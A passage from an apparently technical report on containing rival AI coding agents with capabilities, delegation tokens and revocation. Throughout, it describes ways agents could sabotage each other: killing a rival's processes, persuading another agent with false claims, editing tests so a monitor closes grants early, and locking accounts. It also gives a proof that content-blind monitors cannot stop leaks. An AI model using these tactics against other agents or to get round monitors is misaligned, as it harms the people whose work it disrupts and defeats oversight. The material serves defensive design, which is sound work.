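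Problems in these areas do occur. seL4 version 16.0.0 fixed a potential kernel crash in cache operations on 32-bit Arm that a program could have triggered by using an outdated capability to a memory page. Such a crash would have stopped all three agents. By contrast, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found an integrity defect in the verified code, about 10,000 lines, since the integrity proofs were finished. Few kernels come as close to meeting the reference monitor's requirement of being small enough to analyse completely.

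The proof applies only to certain versions of the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists an integrity proof for one 32-bit Arm configuration and one for 64-bit RISC-V, and the announcement *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* adds 64-bit Arm. The list includes no integrity proof for 64-bit x86, which many production servers use, and the Foundation classifies multicore seL4 as unverified. An operator who ran seL4 on a multicore x86 server would get its capability design without the full proof.

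### The three systems compared

| | FreeBSD with Capsicum | Fuchsia | seL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a program needs to stop another | A process descriptor with CAP_PDKILL, and an account that may signal the process | A handle to the process or its job, with the destroy right | A capability to the thread's control block |
| Who receives it first | The process that calls `pdfork` | The program that creates the process or job | The program that creates the control block |
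| How it reaches others | Inheritance or a local socket | A message, if the handle has the transfer right | A copy into another capability table, or a message over a channel that allows it |
| Can the holder pass on a weaker version? | Yes, without CAP_PDKILL | Yes, without the destroy right | No; a server in between must limit requests |
| What one call stops | One process | One process, or everything in a job | One thread |
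| What a rival without it sees | ECAPMODE or ENOTCAPABLE | ZX_ERR_BAD_HANDLE or ZX_ERR_ACCESS_DENIED | An error, or a fault that pauses the rival |
| What a reviewer may overlook | Inherited descriptors; closing the last one | Handles to a parent job | Capabilities to the underlying memory |
| If the supervisor crashes | The agents die, unless another program holds their descriptors or they started with PD_DAEMON | The agents keep running | The agents keep running until something deletes the last capabilities to their threads |

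Fuchsia's jobs suit agents that start many short-lived processes, because the supervisor can stop all of an agent's processes without keeping a list of them. FreeBSD is closest to the software that coding agents already use. seL4 has the strongest evidence that its rules hold, but the designer has to build more of the surrounding system.

### The three agents with separate process rights

On any of these systems, the supervisor can start the three agents and keep the right to stop each one. It gives no agent a right over another. When the Go agent starts its test server, it receives the right to stop that server, and the Rust agent receives nothing. (On seL4, the supervisor needs a capability for each of an agent's threads, but the principle is the same.)

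The Rust agent can't stop process 4127 directly. It also can't do so through the clean-up service if that service now requires a right to the process instead of a process number. The TypeScript agent can't help, because it has no right to the process either.

The Go agent has that right, and the Rust agent could persuade it to pass the right on. The kernel would accept the transfer because it can't distinguish a sensible request from a trick. The supervisor should also verify any report that the Go agent has hung, for instance by checking whether the agent has recently used the processor or written output.

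When the supervisor stops the Go agent, it also needs to stop the test server. On FreeBSD, the server stops when the agent does, if the agent held the only descriptor for the server. On Fuchsia, the supervisor can stop both by killing the Go agent's job. On seL4, the supervisor needs capabilities to the server's threads or to the memory they were created from, so it should keep the original capability to any memory it gives an agent.

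Process rights don't cover other ways to disable an agent, such as taking a port or overwriting a file. Fuchsia's kernel, like Linux's, may also kill processes when memory runs low, whereas a program on seL4 can use only memory it has capabilities for.

### Imitating the design on Linux

Most operators will keep their agents on Linux, where a tool server can offer something similar. A tool server is a program that carries out an agent's tool calls, such as an MCP server. Suppose one tool server starts all processes for the three agents and keeps a separate table for each agent:

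1. The Rust agent calls `start_process` with a command.
2. The tool server runs the command, keeps a pidfd for the new process and stores it as entry 3 in the Rust agent's table.
3. It returns the number 3 to the agent.
4. When the agent later calls `stop_process` with 3, the server looks up entry 3 in the Rust agent's table and signals that process.

Entry 3 in the Go agent's table refers to a different process, and no number in the Rust agent's table refers to that process. The tool server should identify the caller by the user ID that the kernel reports, as the account service does.

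Giving each agent its own table is safer than using one shared table with long, secret references. A model handles references as text and may copy one into a commit message or the shared log, where a rival can read it. If a secret reference works for anyone who has it, the rival can then stop the process. With separate tables, a copied reference such as the number 3 is useless to the rival, because the server looks it up in the rival's own table.

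But these tables restrict only requests that go through the tool server. As with capability gating, an agent that also has a shell can get around them if its account is allowed to signal the process. Taking away the shell isn't enough for a coding agent, because its job is to write and run programs. The Rust agent could put a `kill` call in its backend's test code and then ask the tool server to run the tests.

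The other routes an audit looks for, such as the Docker socket or cloud credentials, would also defeat the design. So would another tool that runs code, or write access to the tool server's program or settings.

The operator therefore has to combine the tool server with the kernel's controls. The server should run each agent's commands under that agent's account, without `sudo`, in a separate process-ID namespace and with Landlock's signal restriction. The kernel then blocks direct attacks, including from code the agent wrote. The tool server, which runs outside these restrictions with CAP_KILL, adds the right that Linux lacks. To let the TypeScript agent stop one of the Go agent's stuck jobs, the staff can add that job to the TypeScript agent's table.

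Such a server could stop any agent's processes, so a mistake in it could make it a confused deputy for all of them. It should be small, contain no model and accept only a few kinds of request. The operator should also not give it a general tool for running commands outside the agents' restricted environments, because an agent could use that tool to kill any process with the server's authority.

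## Narrowing authority when it is passed to another agent

The tool server's tables determine which jobs each agent can stop, but agents also start sub-agents, which need some of the same rights. If the Rust agent gives all its rights to a sub-agent that runs tests, the sub-agent's mistakes can do as much damage as the Rust agent's. A capability system can let the Rust agent pass on a weaker version of a right it holds, but not a stronger one.

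### The attenuation rule

Let a right be *R* = (*P*, *X*, *t*, *d*), where *P* is the set of permitted operations, *X* the set of objects they apply to, *t* the expiry time and *d* the remaining delegation depth, meaning how many more times holders may pass the right on in a row. If *d* is greater than zero, the holder may create a child right *R′* = (*P′*, *X′*, *t′*, *d′*) as long as

*P′* ⊆ *P*,  *X′* ⊆ *X*,  *t′* ≤ *t*  and  0 ≤ *d′* < *d*.

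Suppose the supervisor lets the Rust agent stop and inspect its jobs `rust-build` and `rust-test` until noon, with depth 2. The Rust agent can let a sub-agent inspect `rust-test` until 10:30, with depth 1. The Rust agent can't grant a right that lasts until 1:00 or covers `go-test`, the Go agent's test server in process 4127.

Each condition carries over from one link to the next, so the right at the end of a chain is never stronger than the right at the start. The depth *d* falls at every step, so a chain that starts with depth 2 has at most two delegations.

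The tool server must not merge separate rights. Suppose the staff let the TypeScript agent inspect `go-test` and stop `go-bench`, a benchmark that often gets stuck. If the server merged these into one right with the operations {inspect, stop} and the objects {`go-test`, `go-bench`}, the agent could also stop `go-test`, which the staff did not intend.

The depth limit is easier to evade than the other conditions. In *Delegated Authority Evaluations*, a report for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Zagidulin and Caballero (2026) describe bans on further delegation as an anti-pattern, because a holder can always forward someone else's requests or share its key. The ban then hides the delegation without preventing it. For example, a sub-agent with depth 0 could still stop `rust-test` whenever another agent asked it to. Depth limits are useful against runaway chains, but a reviewer shouldn't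 rely on them to keep a right limited to one agent.

Some designers reject the rule. AAuth is a draft protocol for agents by a co-author of OAuth, the standard that lets one web service use another on a person's behalf. In a chain of AAuth calls, an agent can receive access that the agent before it never had. According to Zagidulin and Caballero, a server representing the user evaluates each step against the overall task. A planning agent can therefore call a specialist without needing the specialist's rights. However, a reviewer can no longer tell from the planner's rights what access its helpers might receive, and has to examine how the server decides.

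### What the rule means for rivals

Suppose the supervisor gives each of the three agents rights over only that agent's jobs. The Rust agent's rights don't cover `go-test`, so neither it nor its sub-agents can derive a right over that job from them. They can get one only if someone who already has a right over `go-test` passes it on. At the start, only the supervisor and the Go agent have that right.

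The rule compares each right with its parent, so it doesn't limit how many rights one agent can collect. The Rust agent could receive one from the supervisor and another from the TypeScript agent, both valid. A reviewer should list everyone who can stop `go-test`, add everyone they could send that right to, and repeat until the list stops growing. The list stays short if the agents can't send rights to each other.

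New jobs need their own rule because no existing right covers them. When the Go agent asks for a job, the tool server creates it and gives the agent a right over it. The server should never let an agent register a process that is already running, because the Rust agent could then register process 4127 as its own.

### Wrappers in object-capability languages

In some programming languages, an ordinary reference to an object can serve as a capability. Code that has the reference can call the object's methods, and other code can't reach the object. E, a language from the late 1990s, works this way. Hardened JavaScript, a restricted form of JavaScript, gives existing code similar protection.

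A programmer attenuates a reference by writing a wrapper, a small object that forwards only some calls. Suppose the supervisor has an object called `server` with three methods. `deploy(slot, build)` installs a build in a slot, which is a directory and test port reserved for one agent. `status()` returns a short text, and `stop()` shuts everything down. The supervisor can make a weaker object for the Rust agent:

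```js
function makeRustAccess(server) {
  return harden({
    deploy: build => { server.deploy('rust', String(build)); },
    status: () => String(server.status()),
  });
}
```

The agent's code receives the object that this function returns and can call `deploy` with a build name. The wrapper always supplies the slot, so the agent can't specify the Go agent's slot. The new object has no `stop` method, so calling `stop` on it causes an error. The two methods can use `server` because they are defined inside a function that has access to it, but code outside that function can't extract `server` from them. `harden` freezes the object so that nobody can replace its methods.

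The Rust agent's code can narrow this access further without asking the supervisor. It could give a monitoring sub-agent a wrapper that exposes only `status`, and that sub-agent could never deploy anything. A wrapper can also check the time before each call, so that the access expires.

A carelessly written wrapper can leak the object it is supposed to protect. If `status()` returned an object with a reference to `server`, the agent could follow the reference and call `stop`. The example prevents this by converting the result to text. It also converts `build`, which prevents a similar leak where the agent supplies an object with its own methods and `server.deploy` passes itself to one of them.

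### Why the language must remove global access

The wrapper would achieve very little in ordinary JavaScript on a server. Under Node.js, the usual program for running JavaScript outside a browser, any code can call `process.kill(4127)` or load the modules that read files and start programs. The Rust agent's code wouldn't need `server.stop()`, because it could use the global `process` object to kill the process with the account's full authority.

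E gives imported code only harmless built-in functions. The main program receives references to files and other resources, and passes the imported code the ones it needs. In Hardened JavaScript, the supervisor can run the agent's code in a compartment, which has its own set of global names. The compartment has no `process` object and no way to load modules unless the supervisor provides them.

Shared built-in functions can also leak references. In ordinary JavaScript, one piece of code can replace the function that every array uses to add an element. If the supervisor's code later added `server` to an array in the same program, the replacement function would receive the reference. Hardened JavaScript freezes the built-in objects before it runs untrusted code. Capabilities of this kind also require a memory-safe language, as Zagidulin and Caballero point out. Code that could read arbitrary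 memory could find references that nobody gave it.

These languages don't limit how much processor time or memory code uses. If the Go and Rust agents' code ran in two compartments of one program, an endless loop in either could freeze both. Each agent's code should therefore run in its own process, with limits set by the operating system. Compilers and the finished Go and Rust backends run outside the language, so they need the kernel's controls too.

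Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, applies a similar restriction to tools that agents write for themselves. Agent libOS is a runtime, a program that agents run inside, and its agents can gain new skills and start child agents. A tool written in TypeScript can't import anything and can reach the rest of the system through only one function. Each request made through that function gets the same checks as a request from a built-in tool.

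An action in Agent libOS needs a capability and must fit the task's limits and the remaining budget. Some actions also need a human's approval, but approval can't replace a missing capability. A child agent's rights can't exceed its parent's. The same applies to an agent restored from a saved state, so an agent can't recover a withdrawn right by going back to an earlier copy of itself.

Zhang tested the runtime on 33 tasks whose actions were scripted rather than chosen by a model. None of the 119 effects was unauthorized, and the runtime blocked no legitimate action. When Zhang switched off the narrowing of child agents' rights, 1 of 120 effects was unauthorized. That count depends on how many tasks tried to misuse a child's rights, so it is weak evidence of how often agents would do so. All 12 further runs with a real model were safe and completed their tasks.

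Agent libOS is not a kernel-level sandbox, and Zhang doesn't claim that its TypeScript restrictions can contain arbitrary code. An agent that is allowed to use a shell can start programs that act with the host account's authority, so the operator would still have to give each of the three agents a separate account.

### Restrictions that a holder cannot remove

A wrapper protects an object inside one program. If the Rust agent sends a right to a sub-agent on another machine, the right has to travel as data, and the recipient could edit ordinary data. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) solves this with a token whose holder can add restrictions but can't remove existing ones.

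The method uses HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work out the key from the code. Suppose the server's deployment service has a secret key *K* and creates a token with a random identifier *n*. It computes

*T*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *n*)

and gives the supervisor *n* and *T*₀. This token allows every operation. Before passing it to the Rust agent, the supervisor adds a restriction, or caveat, using *T*₀ as the key:

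*T*₁ = HMAC(*T*₀, "slot = rust")

The Rust agent receives *n*, the text of the caveat and *T*₁, but not *T*₀. It can add a caveat for its monitoring sub-agent in the same way:

*T*₂ = HMAC(*T*₁, "operation = status")

The sub-agent receives *n*, both caveats and *T*₂. To remove the last caveat, it would need *T*₁, which it can't recover from *T*₂. If it deleted only the caveat's text, the code would no longer match. When the sub-agent presents the token, the deployment service recomputes the whole chain from *K*. It accepts the request only if the final code matches and the request satisfies every caveat.

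Caveats can also depend on the circumstances of a request, such as the time or the sender's network address. An address wouldn't distinguish the three agents, because they share a server. A caveat can instead require fresh proof from another service, for example that the staff have approved the deployment.

Macaroons have two disadvantages here. Anyone who copies one can use it, within its caveats, which Zagidulin and Caballero consider dangerous for agents. Also, only the service holding *K* can check a macaroon, as Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge. If several servers had to check the same tokens, each would need *K* and could then create unrestricted tokens of its own.

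### What the IETF draft adds

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a format that avoids both problems. It is an individual draft from June 2026, not an adopted standard, so its details may change. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a September draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, takes a similar approach and is intended to converge with Niyikiza's proposal.

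Each token carries a digital signature, which the signer makes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. A server that checks tokens therefore needs only the original issuer's public key and can't use it to create tokens. The token also names its holder's public key. For each tool call, the holder must sign a new statement containing the tool's name and arguments, so a copied token is useless without the holder's private key.

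The draft replaces free-form caveats with a fixed set of constraints, such as requiring an argument to equal one value, come from a list or stay within a range. Software can compare these constraints to check that a child token's are at least as strict as its parent's before anyone uses the token. Once a token restricts any of a tool's arguments, the checker rejects calls that include an argument the token doesn't mention. Otherwise an agent could evade a limit on `job` by adding an argument such as `all_jobs`.

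Niyikiza describes the comparison of constraints as the novel part of the design, and its formal verification was still in progress in June.

### One token through two delegations

At nine o'clock, the supervisor gives the Rust agent token A. The agent derives token B for a sub-agent that runs tests, and that sub-agent derives token C for a helper that cleans up afterwards. The tokens name jobs instead of process IDs because Linux reuses process IDs.

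| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Supervisor | Rust agent | Test sub-agent |
| Holder | Rust agent | Test sub-agent | Clean-up helper |
| Jobs that `stop_job` may stop | `rust-build`, `rust-test`, `rust-bench` | `rust-test`, `rust-bench` | `rust-test` |
| May call `status` | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expires | 12:00 | 10:30 | 10:10 |
| Delegations so far | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Most delegations allowed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
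| Link to parent | None | Hash of A | Hash of B |

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. It ties each token to one particular parent, even if the parent's holder has several similar tokens.

At 10:05, the helper asks the tool server to stop `rust-test`. It sends all three tokens and a freshly signed statement of the request. The server then does the following:

1. It checks A's signature with the supervisor's public key.
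2. It checks B's signature with the key named in A, and C's with the key named in B.
3. It confirms that each child has the right hash, expires no later than its parent, and allows no tool or job that its parent doesn't.
4. It confirms that the chain has no more than two delegations and that no token has expired.
5. It confirms that C allows `stop_job` for `rust-test`.
6. It checks the signed statement with the helper's public key, then stops the job.

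If the helper names `go-test`, its request fails at step 5. If the test sub-agent signs a new token that allows `go-test`, the signature is valid, but the request fails at step 3 because B doesn't include that job. A third delegation fails at step 4, as does any request with C after 10:10. If the Go agent copies C from the shared log, its request fails at step 6 because it can't produce the signature.

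The server must also keep a record of the signed statements it has accepted. Niyikiza recommends accepting a statement within 30 seconds of its creation, to allow for clocks that differ slightly. Without the record, a rival that had copied the helper's request to stop `rust-test` could send it again within that time and stop the job after the Rust agent had restarted it. The draft therefore requires the record for any tool where it matters if the same request runs twice.

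On an IETF mailing list, Neil Madden objected that the draft lacks a protection that macaroons have. Adding a caveat to a macaroon replaces its old authentication code, so the recipient never has the less restricted version. In the draft's chains, the helper sends tokens A and B, which are still valid, along with C. Madden asked what would stop an agent from using them. Niyikiza replied (2026) that each token works only with its own holder's private key, but agreed that the draft doesn't provide the protection Madden described.

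The design therefore depends on keeping those keys secret. If the three agents shared a Linux account, the Go agent could read the Rust agent's key file and use token A. Separate accounts would prevent that, but a misled agent might still reveal its own key. Zagidulin and Caballero conclude that a conventional program should hold the keys and sign for the agent. On the example server, that program could be the tool server, as long as it can identify which agent is calling.

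### AgentCap's delegation chain

In *AGENTCAP*, Suresh and Gao (2026) built a system that gives an agent a short-lived signed token for each tool call. A policy engine, which contains no model, decides whether to issue the token. A separate gateway checks the token before the call reaches the tool.

Each token covers one action on one resource. An agent that delegates a token can't change either, but it can reduce the number of permitted calls or the lifetime, and it must reduce the remaining depth. To give a sub-agent fewer powers, it passes on fewer tokens. The gateway checks the chain from the last token back to the one that the policy engine signed. (The call limit applies to each child separately, so several children could together make more calls than their parent was allowed.)

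Delegation also requires a policy rule that names the type of agent delegating and the type receiving. The operator could allow the supervisor to delegate to the three agents and each agent to delegate to its own sub-agents, but write no rule for delegation between rivals. The Rust agent then couldn't get a token from the Go agent even if the Go agent agreed.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap mainly on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of tasks in which hidden instructions try to make an agent misuse its tools. On AgentDojo's 949 attacks, AgentCap reduced the success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4, both older OpenAI models. On InjecAgent's 1,054 attacks, the rate fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4. AgentCap also lowered the share of tasks the agents completed when there was no attack, by between 2.0 and 7.2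 percentage points.

These benchmarks test how an agent handles misleading text and don't cover how conflicting agents treat each other. The evidence on delegation comes from small prepared scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand a delegated right or reuse it in another session. Checking a chain of three delegations took about 0.15 milliseconds, so such checks are unlikely to be too slow to use.

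Each benchmark result comes from a single run, and Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand. Some of the remaining attacks succeeded because a policy left an important argument unprotected. Suresh and Gao leave two problems to future work: attackers who adapt to the system, and delegation between agents run by different organizations.

### What DelegateGuard can and cannot prevent

In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) focus on data leaks. A trusted program turns the user's task into a grant that lists a purpose, types of data, operations, destinations and a delegation depth. Agents can delegate only narrower grants, and a monitor outside the model checks every action that moves data. Grants in their prototype have no expiry times, though they note that an operator could add them.

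In 45 prepared attacks, agents tried to send data to a forbidden destination, expand their authority or use a cancelled grant. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. Tran-Truong and colleagues call this a conformance check because any correct implementation of the rules would block these attacks. They also gave the malicious instructions to two small open models, which tried to follow them in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases. DelegateGuard blocked every attempt.

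DelegateGuard's protection was less complete in a test with longer conversations, where it reduced the number of attacked tasks that leaked data from 38 of 45 to 9. All nine leaks occurred in a code-review task, where the agent put the secret in a public comment it had permission to post.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can prevent such leaks. Their proof assumes that the monitor looks at who is acting, the purpose, the type of data, the operation, the destination and the chain of grants, but not at the content or amount of data:

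1. Take a destination that outsiders can read and that some agent may legitimately use.
2. Let the agent send a harmless message there. The monitor permits it.
3. Replace the harmless message with a secret and leave everything else the same.
4. The monitor sees exactly the same information as before, so it must permit this message too, and outsiders can read the secret.

The same reasoning applies to actions that disable another agent. If a monitor checks only whether the Rust agent may message the Go agent, it will allow "the staff have cancelled your migration" as well as "my tests have finished". If it checks only which slot a deployment uses, it will allow a backend that fills the disk as well as one that works. Narrower rights reduce the number of ways one agent can disable another, but each remaining way needs a check on content or a limit on its effects.

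Content checks also make mistakes. Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with a monitor that blocked any message containing the secret. In 26 attacks, many of which stayed within the agents' rights, DelegateGuard let three leaks through. The content monitor let none through, but it also blocked four of five legitimate messages.

The initial grant matters as much as the later narrowing. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary external destination to the initial grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though the monitor worked correctly.

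### Persuading a better-placed agent

An agent that can't obtain a right may still persuade someone who has it to use it. Attenuation doesn't prevent this, because no right is passed on. In a case described earlier, a researcher with no authority over an agent's mailbox talked the agent into resetting it. The Rust agent could try the same approach with the clean-up service, the TypeScript agent or the Go agent itself.

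A service should act only with the rights presented in the request, as already suggested for the clean-up service. The Rust agent has no token that allows `stop_job` for `go-test`, so the service refuses its request, even if the agent makes a convincing case that the job has hung. Niyikiza's draft relies on the same principle.

The service must also discard each token once it has handled the request it came with. If it kept a token that the Go agent sent an hour earlier, it might use that token to stop `go-test` on the Rust agent's behalf.

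The answer is weaker for an agent, because it reads messages from others while using the rights it has for its own task. Suresh and Gao keep messages and authority separate, so a message from the Rust agent doesn't give the TypeScript agent any new rights, but it may still influence how the TypeScript agent uses the rights it has. If the staff have allowed the TypeScript agent to stop `go-bench`, the Rust agent could tell it that the benchmark is stuck when it is about to finish. If the TypeScript agent then asked to stop the benchmark, its request would be properly authorized.

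AgentCap can catch some of these cases by tracking where an argument came from. The operator can mark messages from other agents as untrusted, and the policy engine then refuses a protected argument that appears only in such messages. This would work if `go-bench` appeared only in the Rust agent's message. But if the staff's instructions to the TypeScript agent also mention `go-bench`, AgentCap accepts the name, and it doesn't check the message's false claim that the job is stuck.

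An operator can let agents help each other more safely by having a separate sub-agent handle each request. When the Rust agent requests help from the TypeScript agent, the supervisor can start a new sub-agent that has only the rights attached to the request. The TypeScript agent never reads the message, and the sub-agent can't stop `go-bench` because the Rust agent didn't have that right to pass on. This takes more computing time, and the sub-agent lacks much of the TypeScript agent's context about the project.

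The Go agent needs the right to stop its own server, so another agent could still persuade it to do so despite these measures. The staff can reduce that risk by telling the agents to accept task changes only from the supervisor, and by having the supervisor send them over a channel that other agents can't write to. The instruction may fail because it relies on the model to follow it. The staff should also check the server's records before acting on an agent's complaint about a rival.

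The simplest protection is not to give the TypeScript agent the right to stop `go-bench`. The tool server could instead stop the benchmark automatically after it has produced no output for an agreed time, so no rival would have a right that the Rust agent could exploit.

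## Deciding who may revoke access, and when

If the Rust agent starts a script that keeps killing the Go agent's server, someone has to take away its rights quickly. But in Anthropic's rival-migration experiment, agents also took away rights, for instance by locking accounts, to shut each other out. Stopping a harmful agent and locking out a rival can be the same operation, and a kernel or tool server can't distinguish the two by motive. So the designer has to decide who may withdraw each right an agent needs.

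### A forwarding object with an off switch

A caretaker is an object that forwards calls to another object until someone switches the caretaker off. C2 Wiki's *Caretaker Pattern* traces the idea to D. D. Redell's 1974 doctoral thesis. Miller and colleagues list three myths about capability systems, including the belief that nobody can revoke a capability.

Suppose the staff let the TypeScript agent stop the Go agent's benchmark, `go-bench`, but want to be able to withdraw that right. In Hardened JavaScript, the supervisor could use this function:

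```js
function makeCaretaker(job) {
  let target = job;
  return harden({
    access: {
      stop: () => {
        if (target === null) throw new Error('revoked');
        target.stop();
      },
    },
    control: { revoke: () => { target = null; } },
  });
}
```

The supervisor gives `access` to the TypeScript agent and keeps `control`. Before the supervisor calls `control.revoke()`, calling `access.stop()` stops the benchmark. Afterward, it only causes an error. Any sub-agent that received `access` from the TypeScript agent also loses the right to stop the benchmark, even if the supervisor never knew about that sub-agent.

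Whoever holds `control` can revoke the right. The supervisor could safely give `control` to the Go agent, because the TypeScript agent can finish its migration without stopping `go-bench`. The supervisor should not let any agent revoke something a rival needs, such as access to the code repository.

A caretaker adds a step to every call, and access fails if the program containing the caretaker crashes. Karp (2026) points out in the mailing-list discussion *Delegation technologies* that systems based on certificates or tokens can avoid the extra step by letting the grantor tell the resource to stop accepting a particular delegation.

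Oliveira (2025) notes in *Capsicum revocable (proxy) file descriptors* that Capsicum on FreeBSD can't quite support this kind of forwarding. A supervisor that may later need to withdraw an agent's right to stop a process should therefore keep the process descriptor and have agents send their requests to the supervisor.

### Revoking everything derived from a capability

seL4 records which capabilities came from which, in a structure called the capability derivation tree. Its revoke operation deletes every capability derived from a chosen one, in all programs' tables, and normally leaves the chosen one intact. The supervisor could use it to control access to the restart server for the test database:

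1. It creates the server's endpoint and keeps the original capability.
2. From the original, it makes a capability with the Rust agent's badge and keeps that too.
3. It copies the badged capability into the Rust agent's table.
4. To cut off the Rust agent, it revokes the badged capability that it kept. The kernel deletes the Rust agent's copy and any copies that the agent passed to its sub-agents.

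If the supervisor revoked the original capability by mistake, the Go and TypeScript agents would lose access as well.

According to Grosvenor and Walker, a copy of a derived capability normally becomes its sibling in the tree. The Rust agent therefore can't revoke copies that it makes from its own copy, but the supervisor can. If the supervisor gave the Rust agent the badged capability itself instead of a copy, the agent could revoke copies made from it. Memory capabilities are also an exception, because copies of them always count as children. The supervisor can prevent an agent from using revoke by withholding the capability to the agent's own table.

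Revocation can stop halfway if it destroys the thread performing it or the storage that holds the capability being revoked. The supervisor should keep its own thread and capability table out of any memory it might need to reclaim.

### Rights that expire unless someone renews them

A lease is a right that ends at a set time unless someone renews it. Suppose the supervisor lets the Rust agent deploy test builds for five minutes at a time and renews the lease every two minutes. If the supervisor stops renewing, the right ends within five minutes without anyone having to revoke it.

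In the discussion with Karp, Matt Rice compared this to a dead man's switch. He argued that an explicit revocation can fail just when someone needs it, because the network connection may be down. Karp agreed that a timeout is a useful backup but thought it was not enough, since the grantor may want to revoke a right before it expires. The supervisor can use both, revoking explicitly for speed and letting the lease end the right if the revocation message doesn't arrive.

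Leases create a new way to disable an agent, because blocking a renewal has the same effect as revoking the right. If agents had to request each renewal, the Rust agent might flood the supervisor with requests until the Go agent's lease ran out. The supervisor can prevent this by renewing leases from its own records, without waiting for a request.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, accept expiry as proof that access has ended only if the time source is trustworthy and clock error has a known limit.

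### Numbered epochs

An epoch is a number that the system stores for an agent or a grant and copies into every handle it issues. Suppose the Rust agent's epoch is 7. The tool server accepts the agent's handles only if they contain 7. When the supervisor raises the stored number to 8, every older handle becomes invalid, including copies in files and messages that nobody could have found. If the staff later want the agent to continue, the supervisor issues new handles containing 8.

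Each agent needs its own epoch. If all three shared one, the supervisor couldn't cut off the Rust agent without also cutting off the other two. The epochs must also survive a restart. If a crash reset the Rust agent's epoch to 7, its old handles would work again.

The mechanisms compare as follows:

| Mechanism | Who can trigger it | When it takes effect | Operations already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
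| Caretaker | The holder of the off switch | At the next call | A call that the caretaker has forwarded continues |
| seL4 revoke | The holder of the parent capability, with access to the table that contains it | When the revoke call returns | A request that the server has received continues; the supervisor can cancel requests still waiting |
| Lease | Anyone who can refuse or block a renewal | When the lease expires | Work continues unless the service checks again |
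| Epoch | Anyone who can change the stored number | At the next check by a server that knows the new number | Work continues unless the service checks again |

### Operations already under way

Suppose the Rust agent asks the deployment service to put its backend on port 8080, and the service queues the request. The staff then tell the supervisor to stop the Rust agent. The agent's process ends and its token no longer works, but the service has already accepted the request. Ten minutes later, the service replaces the production backend with the Rust version.

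Zhu and Wang explain why the usual confirmations don't show that an agent's work has stopped. An acknowledged cancellation shows only that a task system accepted or attempted it. When a process ends, work it handed to other programs or scheduled for later can continue. Revoking a token may leave tokens derived from it valid and may not cancel requests a service has already accepted.

Their solution combines an epoch with a "fence", a check at the point where an action takes effect. The supervisor first retires the agent's epoch so nobody can issue new rights under it. Each service then rejects actions that depend on the old epoch, even if it accepted the request earlier. In the example, the deployment service would check the Rust agent's epoch again immediately before changing the backend.

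In Zhu and Wang's tests, a worker process reported that it was ready to act, acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to act anyway. The action succeeded in both runs that relied on cancellation and in one run that retired the epoch but had no fence. It failed in all four runs that retired the epoch and had a fence, including one after a restart and one in which a process had started with out-of-date records. The runs used no outside services, so they test the method's logic but not how well real providers could support it.

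A fence can't undo an action that took effect before the fence was in place. If the Rust backend is already running on port 8080, someone has to restore the old backend separately.

Some providers can neither report what is still pending nor block it. For these, Zhu and Wang's system reports the result as indeterminate and never treats a timeout as success. Staff should also assume that an agent's work may still be active until each service confirms that the work has stopped.

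### PORTICO's grant-and-close cycle

An agent may need a right for only part of a task. PORTICO, a reference monitor for coding agents that Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, describes, withdraws such rights when that part is done. In its main example, an agent adds a timeout option to a program's API file and then has to make a matching change in `src/serialization.py`:

1. A written contract for the task lists the files the agent may use from the start, others it may request, and the events that end each temporary grant.
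2. The agent requests access to the serialization file. The monitor checks the contract and issues handles tied to an epoch.
3. The agent reads and edits the file through these handles.
4. The tests pass, and the monitor closes the grant. The handles disappear from the agent's tools, and the monitor rejects any attempt to reuse them.

PORTICO closes a grant only on the basis of results from tests that the monitor itself started, phase changes reported by the workflow software, or decisions by an authenticated person. Neither the Go agent nor a rival can therefore close the Go agent's grant by claiming that the Go agent is done.

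A rival might still be able to cause one of the trusted events, although Santos-Grueiro did not test this. If the Rust agent could edit the Go agent's tests, it could replace a failing test with one that always passes, and the monitor would close the grant too early. The tests that control a grant should be stored where rivals can't write.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same times but never withdrew it. Both versions completed all ten runs without going beyond the contract. When the agent tried to read the file again after the grant should have ended, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts and the comparison version permitted all ten. In six other cases, a model followed an instruction to reuse an old handle to change a file, alter version-control data or contact another computer. PORTICO blocked all six actions, and the comparison version carried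 them out.

These results confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't show how often agents misuse old access. The effect of closing grants on task completion is more informative. In a set of 42 trials on real code repositories, PORTICO completed 31 tasks, compared with 42 without revocation. Some contracts closed a grant too early or gave no way to reopen it, and some models didn't ask for access again.

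PORTICO handled requests one at a time in the tests. If several requests can run at once, the monitor must check the handle again immediately before each effect, for the same reason that a deployment service needs a fence.

### When one revocation disables two agents

Suppose all three agents need the test database. The supervisor gives access to the Rust agent, which passes it on to the Go agent. If the supervisor later revokes the Rust agent's access, the Go agent loses access too, although it did nothing wrong.

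This cascade is often desirable. Karp argues that a revocation must cover everyone further down the chain, because the revoked agent could otherwise keep acting through an accomplice. In the same discussion, Rob Meijer described an alternative in which later grants survive and the original grantor decides what to do with each. Karp replied that the original grantor rarely knows who received those grants. A cascade is the right result for the Rust agent's own sub-agents, but it effectively locks out the Go agent.

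Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should lose a right. Let *D* be the network of grants and *e* the grant that someone withdraws. Let *reach(D)* be the set of agents that can trace an unbroken chain of grants back to the original source, here the supervisor. The agents that should lose the right are

*T*(*e*, *D*) = *reach*(*D*) ∖ *reach*(*D* ∖ {*e*}),

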